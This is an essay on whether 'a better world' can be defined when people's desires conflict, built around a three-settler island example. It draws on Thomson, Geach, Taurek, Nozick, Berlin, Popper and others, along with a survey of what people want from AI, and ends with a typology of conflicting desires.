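# Whether a better world can be defined when people's desires conflict, and whether smarter machines could resolve the conflict

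## What it means to call one world better than another

People who try to improve the world disagree about what would improve it, and one person may spend her life working for a change that her neighbour dreads. This raises the question of whether "a better world" means anything definite when people want different worlds. Philosophers study the question in value theory, which examines what makes things good, bad or better than others, and economists study it in social choice theory, which examines how to combine many people's rankings into one. Artificial intelligence raises the further question of whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could find or invent a world that nobody would object to. Even a superintelligence would need some test for whether it had found a better world, so "better" has to be defined first.

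Calling one world better than another requires a standard. A coast road may be better than the motorway because it is prettier, or worse because it takes an hour longer, and two drivers who agree on these facts can still choose differently. The purpose of a trip usually supplies the standard, but a world has no purpose that everyone accepts, so people bring their own standards to it. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, an essay on whether language models could judge fairness impartially, lists some that theorists of justice have proposed, including social harmony, desert, respect for rights, equal liberty, total welfare and freedom from domination. Neuman holds that these are different answers to the question of what people owe one another. Two people could therefore agree on every statistic about a country and still disagree about whether it had got better.

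### Three people and an island

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are about to settle an empty island and have four plans for it. Under Wilderness, they leave almost all of the island as they found it. Under City, they build a city. Under Congregation, the whole island lives by one religious rule. Under the Split, each of the other three plans gets a third of the land. Each settler scores every plan from 0 to 10 by how much he or she wants the island to turn out that way.

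| | Wilderness | City | Congregation | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Chloe | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Ana and Ben find the Split acceptable, since a third of an island is a decent amount of forest or city. Chloe would also get a third, but she scores the Split at 3, below even the Wilderness, because she minds how the other two live.

These scores record desires. To desire something is to want one state of affairs rather than another, and when someone ranks several options, the desire is usually called a "preference". A person's interests are whatever in fact makes their life go well, whether or not they want it. Ben may want to live on fried fish even though eating vegetables is in his interest. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience and freedom from pain. Desire theorists say it is getting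 what one wants, or would want if well informed. Others list goods, such as friendship, that they think improve a life even if the person living it does not care for them. A value is a standard by which someone judges what is worth wanting, both for themselves and for other people. Chloe's wish for a window facing the sea is only a desire, but her faith is a value, which she applies to Ben as well as to herself.

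The same distinctions matter to people who build AI systems. Neuman points out that "alignment", the effort to make such systems behave as humans would want, can aim at human intentions, preferences or values, and that these can differ. A system may carry out an instruction exactly and still damage the deeper interests of the person who gave it. It may also satisfy preferences that are prejudiced or self-defeating.

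"Better" can be divided in a similar way. A change is better for someone if it improves how that person's life goes, or if it improves things by that person's own standard. It is better overall if it improves the world as a whole. When Ana says that the island would be better wild, she could mean better for her or better overall, and it is easy to slip from one meaning to the other without noticing. Chloe's 3 is hard to interpret even if we consider only what is better for her. The Split is plainly bad by her own standard, but it is much less clear whether her life would go badly under it, since her own third would be just as she likes it and everything she objects to would happen across the boundary.

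For some changes these distinctions hardly matter. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. Suppose the island has malaria and the settlers can get rid of it without giving anything up. All three want that, whichever plan they adopt, and few people would hesitate to call the island better for it. But no move between the four plans is a Pareto improvement. If the settlers move from Wilderness to the Split, Ben goes from 0 to 7, but Ana loses three points and Chloe loses one. Ben loses three if they move to the Split from City, and Chloe loses seven if they move to it from Congregation. If they leave the Split, Ben loses seven points under Wilderness, Ana loses three under City, and Ana loses seven under Congregation. Any move among the other three plans takes away somebody's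 10. Anyone who calls one of these plans better overall than another therefore needs a reason other than unanimity. Adding up the scores is a contested way to get one, because nothing so far shows that Ana's 7 is as much as Ben's.

### The case against "better" with nothing after it

Several philosophers have argued that there is no such ground, because the phrase "a better state of affairs" has no clear meaning unless it refers to someone or some purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, gives the example of a football final in which her team beats yours. She says "That's good" and you say "That's bad". Thomson considers several ways to decide who is right. One is to say that only the effects of the result, and not the result itself, are good or bad. But then someone has to say which effects are good in themselves, and the obvious candidates are open to doubt. A woman's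 surviving a gunshot seems good until we learn that the man shot her because she was trying to murder him, and that she now succeeds.

Thomson also rejects judging an event by how many people it is good for and how good it is for each. Suppose she could make a large profit by causing you a small loss, and nobody else would be affected. On this view, the mere fact that she gains more than you lose counts in favour of her doing it, and Thomson thinks it does not. She concludes that people cannot answer "Which events are good?" because there is no such question. If she is right, this is a problem for consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will make the world go best.

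Thomson was building on a point about grammar that Peter Geach made in *Good and Evil* (1956). Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective because it can be split off from its noun. A red book is red, and it is a book. "Big" can't be split off this way. If a big flea were simply a flea and big, then, since fleas are animals, it would also be a big animal. Geach calls adjectives of this kind attributive, and argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red but not what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together, you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car" in the same way, because you have to know what cars are for to judge whether one is good.

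Geach argues that words such as "event" and "thing" are too empty to supply a standard of goodness, as "car" does. His example is the murder of Caesar. It was bad for Caesar as a living creature, but it suited his wish to be worshipped as a god, and we can also judge whether his killers did a good or bad deed. Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event. Thomson adds a test. St Francis was good and chocolate is good, so if both have the same property, goodness, it should make sense to ask which is better.

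Philippa Foot reached a similar position by different reasoning. In Voorhoeve's interview with her, *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she recalled that she could never make sense of ideas like "the best state of affairs", as she could of virtues and vices. Her paper "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985) discusses why consequentialism remains compelling even to people who reject it, because it seems absurd to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Foot doubts whether there are better and worse states of affairs in the sense that the argument needs. Leopards' speed is good for leopards and bad for gazelles, and it is hard to see what we would add by asking whether it is simply good.

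In the most uncomfortable version, Taurek (1977) imagines in *Should the numbers count?* that he must choose between saving the life of David, a man he knows and likes, and saving the lives of five others. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz, 2022) quotes him declining to call the five deaths worse than the one unless he can add "to whom or for whom or relative to what purpose". The five deaths are worse for the five and David's is worse for David, but nobody suffers all five deaths, just as many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine.

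### What people understand when they compare worlds

Still, people do seem to understand such comparisons. Two worlds might be alike except that a million people wake up in agony every morning in one and wake up well in the other. Hardly anyone would need to ask what it means to call the second world better.

A follower of Taurek can agree that the painless world is better. It is better for a million people and worse for none, so it is a Pareto improvement, and Muñoz argues that Taurek can accept those out of concern for each person separately. The harder comparison is between agony for five people and agony for a different, sixth person. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) concedes to Taurek that nobody's loss grows when more people suffer the same loss, then asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. That seems the right question. Taurek has shown that no single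 victim bears the total, but this makes the total unimportant only if we already assume that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for some particular person.

Some of the appeal of Taurek's view may come from its fairness, since he would give each person an equal chance of being saved. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that tossing a coin can be right, for example when choosing whether to save 1,000,000 people or 1,000,001, but gives a different reason. It holds that the extra life counts, and that the value of giving everyone an equal chance may outweigh it.

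Muñoz identifies another logical problem with Taurek's view. Suppose you own one dose of a drug. Aaron and Alex need half a dose each to survive, and Betty needs all of it. Taurek thinks the number of people saved does not matter, so for him saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. If "at least as good as" worked like "at least as tall as", it would follow that saving Aaron alone is at least as good as saving both men. Yet saving both is better, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. Some defenders answer that saving Aaron alone is a special case, because it wastes half a dose and lets Alex die for nothing. Muñoz replies that Taurek in particular cannot say this, because a pointless death is no worse for the person who dies than an unavoidable one.

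Muñoz does not think this problem is fatal to Taurek's view. A follower of Taurek could stop treating the value of an outcome as a single number and instead use a list with one entry per person. Saving Aaron would be (1, 0) and saving Betty (0, 1), and one list would beat another only if it were higher for someone and lower for no one. Muñoz proposes this for cases where the harms are similar in size. The stakes on the island are not, but if we use lists there anyway, Wilderness becomes (10, 0, 4) and the Split becomes (7, 7, 3), and neither these nor any of the other plans beats another. "Better overall" now means only "Pareto improvement", so it cannot rank the plans the settlers have to choose between.

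Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, report two standard objections to Geach's grammatical argument. The first is that the same adjective can be used both with and without reference to a particular role or kind. A man may be famous as a stamp collector without being simply famous, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous, and perhaps pleasure is simply good. The second is that if English has no word for plain goodness, philosophers can coin one, as physicists do. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) similarly concludes that the meanings of words neither rule out plain goodness nor guarantee that it exists.

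Almotahari and Hosein nevertheless side with Geach and Thomson, with an argument meant to avoid both objections. If there were a property of being simply good, people could think about it, and so could express it by saying "Pleasure is good". They could then use "good" in the same sense in "a good car", just as they can use "red" in "a red car". But they cannot, so there is no such property, and a newly coined word would have nothing to refer to. Almotahari and Hosein also don't think it helps to speak of a "good possible world". A famous gardener is famous as a gardener, but a famous object isn't famous as an object, and "possible world" seems to them as empty as "object" in this respect.

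They do leave one option open, and it is enough for most purposes. Someone could hold that people should bring about as much pleasure as possible, or reduce agony, prevent early deaths or increase freedom, without calling anything good. Foot had allowed something similar. She thought it makes sense to call it a good thing that a disaster did not happen, because a benevolent person, who wants others to fare well, sees it that way. She objected that consequentialists take this one virtue's point of view for the whole of morality, when justice, for example, may require a man to repay a debt whether or not the world goes better for it.

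So the two sides are closer than they appear. The sceptics are right that "better" on its own leaves out the standard. But anyone can state the standard, and "better, in that fewer people are in agony" is a claim about whole worlds that others can understand and check. However, a standard everyone accepts, such as this one, may not help Ana, Ben and Chloe choose between their four plans, since nobody need be in agony under any of them.

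### What could make a standard the right one

When people's standards do conflict, it matters what kind of thing a standard is, and here there are three main positions.

Moral realists think the standard exists independently of what anyone thinks or feels about it. Sprigge (1987) suggests that a judgement is objectively true if assenting to it registers something that is there anyway. If Ana says the island would be better overall as a wilderness, and Ben says it would be better as a city, on this view at least one of them is wrong, just as someone can be wrong about the height of a hill.

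Subjectivists hold that what counts as better depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging. In the version current in Oxford when Foot began to write, calling something better mainly expresses an attitude towards it, so Ana and Ben could know all the same facts, disagree completely, and neither be mistaken. Foot told Voorhoeve that the news of the concentration camps, in 1945, convinced her that this could not be right. If it were, nobody could tell a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" and mean anything substantial by it; there would only be a "stand-off". A subjectivist can answer that a stand-off gives nobody a reason to put up with Nazis, but Foot wanted to know what the Nazi had got wrong. Her own reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, was that public criteria govern moral words, so individual speakers cannot make them mean whatever they please.

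Relativists hold that a claim that one thing is better than another is true or false only by the standard of some person, culture or tradition. "The Wilderness is better" may be true by Ana's standard and "the City is better" true by Ben's. These claims don't contradict each other, just as "it is noon", said in Lisbon, doesn't contradict "it is one o'clock", said at the same moment in Madrid. The difficulty for relativists is explaining why Ana and Ben feel that they are arguing.

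Many people hold some mixture of these views. Thomson found that her first-year students had no doubt that it is wrong to lie and cheat for profit, but when she asked about a man who disagreed, they said that it was all a matter of opinion, not that he was mistaken. Thomson and her allies have doubts about "a better state of affairs", but they do not share the students' view. Geach thought that whether something is a good knife does not depend on anyone's tastes. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes that Geach's argument led him to reject both expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes, and the kind of realism that makes goodness a property outside nature. Thomson believed that people find out all the time whether a pen is good or whether hot lemonade would be good for a sore throat. These philosophers doubt that there is a further fact, beyond ordinary ones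 like these, about which world is best.

Thomson also distinguishes what she calls shallow scepticism, the worry that nobody can trace all the consequences of an action, from deep scepticism, the worry that even someone who knew them all couldn't tell which were good. A superintelligence could do much to address shallow scepticism. It might work out what life under each plan for the island would be like in fifty years, and some of the scores in the table would surely change as a result. If realism is true, there may also be a fact for it to discover about which plan is better. If subjectivism or relativism is true, the settlers could learn every consequence of every plan and still hold different standards, unless learning the consequences brought their standards closer together.

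## Why a world shaped to one person's desires may be a dystopia to others

On the island, each settler's favourite plan is one that somebody else scores 0. The example is artificially neat, but many people suspect that the real world is not so different, and that anyone who could arrange everything to his own liking would make a place that others could hardly bear. Written out as an argument, the suspicion runs as follows:

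1. People differ in what they want most.
2. A world arranged to satisfy one set of desires as fully as possible gives up things that other people care about.
3. Those other people have to live in it.
4. So that world may be a dystopia to them.

A dystopia here means a world that is hateful to live in, which is much worse than a world that falls short of the best. Ben might score the Wilderness 0 only because it is the dullest of four pleasant plans, and still live there quite contentedly. So as well as showing that people have different favourites, we have to explain why one person's favourite would deprive others of something they can't happily do without.

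### How much people differ

The best-known argument that people's ideals differ is in the last chapter of the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks for whom "the best of all possible worlds" would be best. He lists three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Henry Ford, Frank Sinatra and the anarchist Emma Goldman, along with you and your parents, and invites the reader to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. The reader must decide whether it would be rural or urban, whether it would be luxurious or austere, whether people would marry, and whether life would be safe or offer danger and chances for heroism. Nozick finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everybody. He advises anyone who wants to design a utopia to reread Shakespeare, Tolstoy and Jane Austen first, as a reminder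 of how much people differ.

Nozick argues that these people may really need different things, not just think they do. Even if there is an objectively best kind of life for each person, those lives may differ so much that no single kind of community could accommodate them all. Or many kinds of life may tie for best. Either view is enough for his argument, so a moral realist can accept it as readily as a subjectivist can. Nozick also points out that none of the utopian writers has every citizen spending the same hours on the same activities. He asks why the reasons for allowing that much variety don't also count against having only one kind of community.

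People could share all their values and still want different worlds. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that two people who both value freedom and security will rank worlds differently if they weigh the two differently. But Bader also notes that Nozick is making a factual claim, and that if everyone's preferences turned out to be the same, a single uniform community would be best. On Bader's reading, the members of a utopia need to agree only about its institutions, so people with very different tastes could share a best world if the same institutions suited them all. They could disagree about some of Nozick's questions, such as how much sport would matter, but they would still have to agree on whether there should be private property.

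*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows how much people differ about one small part of the world, the behaviour of conversational AI. The study analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, an earlier survey with respondents from 75 countries. Each respondent imagined giving instructions to an AI and wrote two to five sentences on how it should always behave and what it should avoid. A researcher labelled every answer with the values it mentioned, using a list adapted from a standard theory of basic human values, and recorded whether the respondent wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently labelled a tenth of the answers. The two agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the study's percentages are rough.

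The most common wish was for truthfulness, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources. Others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted claims that were unpopular or that they thought others were censoring. An AI that reported the medical consensus would seem truthful to someone who trusts doctors and evasive to someone who doesn't. In one of the PRISM conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the factually correct replies for propaganda.

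Some wishes were directly opposed. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (restrictions meant to stop an AI from producing harmful material), 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some calling them censorship. Developers commonly train an AI by asking people which of two answers they prefer and combining the choices into a single score for the AI to maximize. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think one score is unlikely to capture wishes like these.

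The low percentages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first, and someone who forgets to mention politeness probably doesn't want a rude machine. However, the respondents were English-speaking online workers, few of them from poorer countries, so the survey may well understate how much people in general differ. The opposed wishes are better evidence, but they come from small groups, such as the 76 of 1,500 respondents who rejected human-likeness. Many of these people could also all have what they want, because one person's AI can be chatty while another's is curt. Conflicting wishes about guardrails are harder to satisfy, because someone who wants an AI without restrictions may want to use it against other people.

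The study's finding about "truthfulness" probably holds for many words in political programmes. Nozick remarks that groups who want to remake society are shrewd not to describe the result in detail. The vaguer the description, the more easily each follower can assume that it includes exactly what he wants.

### What one person's best world gives up

Different desires would do little harm if all good things were compatible. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, Isaiah Berlin says that most of the great moral and political thinkers he read as a student believed something like this. They held that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers all fit together, so someone who knew them all would know what a perfect life was.

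Reading Machiavelli shook Berlin's faith that true values cannot conflict. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and resourceful citizens, and he observed that people who practised the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering would never build one. He thought nobody could combine the two moralities, and he left his readers to choose between them without saying that the Christian virtues were false.

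Berlin came to think that such conflicts are everywhere. Complete liberty for wolves, he says, is death to the lambs. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and spontaneity is hard to combine with the careful planning that a society's welfare may depend on. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from a lecture he gave in 1958, he imagines someone replying that all these values must somehow be compatible, or else the universe is not a harmony. In 1988 he answered that anyone who promises a world where liberty never conflicts with equality must mean something different by those words. If he is right, a world that contained every good thing would be as incoherent as a four-sided triangle, and no amount of ingenuity could produce it.

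Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. He thought that people could understand the ideals of a distant culture, and see how a person might live a full life by them, without wanting to adopt them. To him, this made ideals different from tastes, such as liking coffee or champagne, about which there is nothing more to say. If he is right, people whose ideals have no place in somebody else's perfect world have lost something of real value.

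Berlin's claim of incoherence is convincing in some cases. For example, nobody can rule over others in a world where nobody has a ruler. It is less convincing for spontaneity and planning, which may conflict only because planning takes so much time and attention. Even when two goods exclude each other, choosing between them need not be painful if one is clearly worth more. Berlin warns against dramatising these conflicts and recommends compromises that provide some liberty and some equality. But a world arranged to satisfy one set of desires as fully as possible would include such compromises only where those desires called for them.

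Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, that such conflicts will matter more as people become better at getting what they want. They note that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and suggest this is because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist will want to cure a child of malaria because the disease is painful, and a desire theorist because it stops the child from doing what she wants. As long as there are diseases to cure, the two can work together and hardly notice that they disagree.

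Suppose the hedonist and the desire theorist then run out of diseases to cure, and have technology that can reshape people's lives and minds in great detail. The hedonist would keep making experience more pleasant, and might end up with something like undifferentiated bliss, in which people have few preferences left. The desire theorist would keep helping people get what they want, and to her a life of bliss without any real preferences might be nearly worthless. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill published by Forethought, also describes the opposite outcome, in which future beings satisfy all their preferences but have little positive experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the situation to two lists of improvements that match at the top. Eventually the lists run out of shared items, and pursuing a nearly ideal future on one view then rules out a nearly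 ideal future on the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some present agreement may result from social pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, until its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation in 1890 that the practice should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that further reflection would make people's views diverge.

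Their contrast between bliss and satisfied preferences is speculative, and it is sharpest for people who take a single theory of wellbeing to its conclusion. Most people care about pleasure, friendship and knowledge, among other things, and would stop well before undifferentiated bliss. Still, the contrast helps explain how one person's ideal could be hateful to someone else rather than merely second best. The first steps towards an ideal usually bring things everyone can use, while the last bring things only its admirers want and take away what everyone else has left. Ana would welcome Ben's first clinic and first road, but she would object strongly if he paved over the last wood.

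### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

The utopias that people have described seem to be unpopular, as we would expect if one person's ideal tends to repel others. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports that he collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged 4 out of 5 or higher. The most popular was one in which everyone could do as they liked without interfering with others, and could afford whatever they wanted. A utopia that centred on government got very low ratings, although the respondents leaned heavily to the left.

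Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people find meaning in challenges and form friendships by facing them together. They sound homogeneous because describing daily life means describing a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily name, and notice when these are missing.

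One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their jobs and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement on most people's lives. But he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis, and by the time he learns that members aren't allowed to thank each other, the community sounds to him much like Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932).

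Huxley's world has peace, great wealth and advanced technology, and many of its inhabitants call it wonderful. The state engineers and raises all children. Romantic love and most other strong feelings have disappeared, and one student remembers with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a lover. The Savage, a character who grew up outside this society, tells one of its rulers that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. The ruler replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, grow old, go hungry and catch typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all. People often admire the novel for turning a utopia into a dystopia, but Karnofsky suspects this is easy, because any sufficiently detailed utopia already makes readers worry about dullness and uniformity, and Huxley only had to exaggerate.

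*Brave New World* fits the argument less well than it first appears to, because the state has made sure that most of the people who live there like it. It is a dystopia mainly to the Savage and to Huxley's readers. Nozick noticed that utopian writers put great emphasis on moulding the young, and he thought they did so because people like us would not fit into their utopias. In his own model of utopia, people can imagine worlds for themselves and others to live in, but they cannot design inhabitants who want above all to live in that particular world. Without this rule, anyone could make a favourite world a utopia for all its inhabitants by imagining inhabitants who wished for nothing better, even if they were slaves.

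Karnofsky is more optimistic. He thinks that better worlds are hard to describe attractively, but that this tells us little about whether they are possible. A description of today's world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, yet he believes it is probably much better than theirs. If so, we should discount some of people's dislike of a strange world. Letting them live there for a while and then asking them again would not settle how much to discount, because they could come to like it either by getting to know it or by being conditioned to like it.

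Asking what the person objects to helps more. If Ana dreads the City because she has never lived in one, a year in a good flat near a park might raise her score. Chloe may have lived in cities all her life and object to how people behave in them, so more time there could easily make her object more.

### Why people might be forced to live in it

People have little reason to fear another person's ideal world if they can stay out of it. Nozick would therefore let people set up many different communities and leave the ones they dislike. But Karl Popper (1948) argued in *Utopia and Violence* that someone who wants a whole society to follow one plan has a reason not to let others go their own way.

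Popper describes an argument that he thinks many people accept without noticing where it leads. An action is rational only if it serves some end, so rational politics must first settle its final end, a blueprint of the ideal state, and then work towards it. Popper objects that no scientific method can choose between final ends. Argument sometimes helps, but it can't always settle disagreements about the ideal state, which are at least partly like disagreements between religions. The utopian believes he can't act rationally until the end is settled, so he must win his rivals over or crush them.

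He will also have to keep doing so. An ideal society takes a long time to build, and people's ideas will change during the work, partly because the work itself changes their lives. If the goal changes too, much of what has been built may no longer serve it. The planners can keep the goal fixed only by suppressing criticism. On Popper's account, then, dissenters live in a dystopia long before the ideal society is finished, however attractive the blueprint was.

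Berlin describes the same danger from the planner's point of view. If I believe I can make mankind happy and harmonious forever, any sacrifice seems justified, and if you resist, I will conclude that you don't know what you need. He attributes this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, and says they sacrificed people for a harmony that nobody has yet seen.

Karnofsky is not sure he follows this reasoning. He replies that plenty of people have strong views about what should be legal today and think them worth fighting over. That seems risky in the same way, yet hardly anyone holds those views in contempt. This is a fair reply, since people have fought over much smaller things than the ideal society. Someone can also have a blueprint and a firm rule against imposing it. Popper does not object to all ideals, and points out that people once thought it impossible to establish civil peace within a state.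 His argument is best taken as a warning about combining a single plan for everybody with a long period of construction and disagreements that discussion cannot end.

### Shared evils and benevolent desires

Everyone would reject a world in which all people suffered as badly as possible for as long as possible, whatever else they disagree about. So one world can be better than another by everybody's standard, and the argument doesn't show otherwise. Neither Popper nor Berlin claims that it does. Popper thinks people can agree much more easily about the worst evils of a society than about its ideal form, because they know poverty, war and disease from experience, or can meet others who do, but know ideal goods only from dreams and from poets. He recommends that politics fight particular miseries and leave the pursuit of happiness to private life. Berlin holds that the first public duty is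 to avoid extremes of suffering.

But people agree about fewer evils than this suggests, though they agree firmly about agony, hunger and disease. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill list features of the present world that different moral outlooks count as catastrophes. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions performed each year. Cosmopolitans, who give the same weight to people of every country, point to restrictive immigration policy. Environmentalists point to the destruction of species, and many religious people to the fact that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. All of these are as present and concrete as Popper's evils, but what one outlook sincerely regards as a catastrophe another may regard as a right.

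The argument may also seem to depend on everyone being selfish. If Ana is benevolent, one of the things she wants most is for Ben and Chloe to get what they want, so a world arranged to suit her should suit them too. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar outlook, "easygoing liberalism", on which people should live the lives they want, largely whatever they choose. In the future they sketch to match it, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and able to choose among many groups and cultures. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this future might contain serious moral flaws, for instance in how it treated digital minds, but few people would call it a dystopia to live in. It also resembles the utopia that did best in Karnofsky's survey. So a world shaped to one person's desires could be quite a good place for others if that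 person were benevolent.

But benevolence does not always help, because people can wish each other well and still disagree about what is good for them. Popper recalls that religious persecutors burned many people alive with the kind intention of saving their souls from hell. Chloe may want Ben to live by her religious rule because she cares about him.

Suppose benevolence means wanting other people to have whatever they want, and Ana becomes so benevolent that she stops caring about forests and wants only this for Ben and Chloe. Ben still wants the City and Chloe still wants the Congregation, so Ana's own desires now conflict, and benevolence alone gives her no way to choose whom to disappoint. Giving each of them half the island might nearly satisfy Ben, who scored the Split at 7 when it gave him only a third. It would satisfy Chloe much less, because she also wants Ben to live differently.

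## The kinds of conflict between desires

If Ben complains that a third of the island is too small for his city, a larger island would satisfy him. It wouldn't help Chloe, who objects to how the other two live, because they would live the same way on a larger scale. These two conflicts need different remedies, and some conflicts may have none.

### Desires that no world could fulfil together

Ben's desire to eat meat is fulfilled if he eats meat and frustrated if he doesn't. Two desires are jointly satisfiable if both are fulfilled in some possible world.

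Suppose Ben and Chloe each want a whole fish but have only one between them. Their desires conflict only in present circumstances, because two fish would satisfy them both. Now suppose Ben wants to eat meat and Ana wants nobody to eat meat. Fulfilling his desire logically rules out fulfilling hers, so neither more food nor a superintelligence could satisfy both.

We can't tell whether two desires are incompatible until we know exactly what each person wants, and people often haven't worked that out for themselves. If Ana only wants nobody to kill animals for food, Ben could eat meat grown from cells and they would both be content, but not if she finds it degrading to eat flesh however it's produced.

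Desires can also be compatible in pairs but incompatible as a group. Suppose Ana wants the island to have a school, Ben wants any school there to be compulsory, and Chloe wants nothing on the island to be compulsory. A compulsory school suits Ana and Ben, a voluntary school suits Ana and Chloe, and having no school suits Ben and Chloe. No option suits all three, so the settlers could not resolve the conflict by reconciling two people at a time.

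The American philosopher Charles Stevenson used a similar idea to explain moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he distinguished disagreement in belief, where people's beliefs cannot all be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their desires or other attitudes cannot all be satisfied and someone wants to make those attitudes agree. Two friends who want to dine together may agree about which restaurants have music and still disagree in attitude, because one wants music and the other wants quiet.

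People can have incompatible desires without disagreeing. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, give the example of two badminton opponents who each want to win. No world fulfils both desires, yet it would be odd to say that the players disagree, since both think winning is worth trying for. People can also disagree when their desires are compatible. In another of the paper's examples, Linda plans never to have an abortion, while Isha doesn't rule one out. Both can carry out their plans, but most people would say that they disagree about abortion. Joint satisfiability, meaning whether any world could give everyone what they want, therefore doesn't show how deeply people disagree. It also doesn't show whether their conflict is bad, since the badminton game would be duller if one player wanted to lose.

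### Seven kinds of conflict

What might end a conflict depends on what it is about. We can ask whether it would continue if resources were unlimited, if everyone knew the relevant facts, if the people involved lived in separate places, or if someone invented a new option.

In the simplest conflicts, people want the same sort of thing and there is too little of it, so having more would satisfy them all. These conflicts can be terrible, as when a hospital has enough medicine for only one of two dying patients. A second dose would end that conflict, but learning more about the patients or moving them to different wards would not.

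Other people want the same result but disagree about how to get it. In one of Stevenson's examples, two researchers both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a proposed treatment would work. Finding out would end their disagreement. Such disagreements are harder to settle when nobody can repeat the experiment. Half of a town may believe that the dam above it will hold, while the other half wants to demolish it before the spring floods. Stevenson's researchers might instead agree about what two treatments would do for two diseases but have money to develop only one, in which case they would need more money rather than more facts.

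Sometimes people want the same thing, and it cannot be divided or copied. Suppose two faiths each believe that their founder died on the same hill, and each wants its temple to be the only one on the summit. Greater wealth would not create another hill where the founder died. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them, but not those in museums or those whose owners are too fond of them to sell. If another collector also wanted every coin, at least one of the two would have to fail.

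Conflicts over rank differ from the others because each person's desire depends on a comparison with other people. Two violinists may each want to be the best in the world, and neither would be satisfied if the other were just as good. Discussions of such conflicts usually start with the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the definition as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some are physically limited, like paintings by the Old Masters. Others are socially limited, like status symbols, which no longer confer status when everyone has one, or undiscovered beaches, which lose their appeal when tourists arrive.

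Hirsch's definition covers much more than rank. It includes access to the sea, which people want for its own sake. Economists now mostly follow Robert Frank, who defines a positional good as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Both definitions include the top place in any ranking, since there can be only one.

Hirsch used the idea to explain why economic growth disappoints people. Once growth has met their basic needs, they want things that growth cannot supply more of. If anyone can have these things, they become crowded, as when one suburb cuts another off from the countryside. If people have to pay for them, the price rises until only the richest can afford them. If people have to qualify for them, as they do for leadership jobs, the qualifications take longer and cost more, and everyone works harder for the same number of jobs. Hirsch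 called this competition zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only what another loses. Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly true when supply is nearly fixed, because a suburb can take a few more houses without being spoiled. When people use up years of effort competing, the result may be worse than zero-sum.

Hirsch's son Donald gives a later example in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. When MIT put all its course materials online for free, it emphasised that they were not the same as an MIT education. The internet had made the knowledge abundant, but MIT had no more places for students than before.

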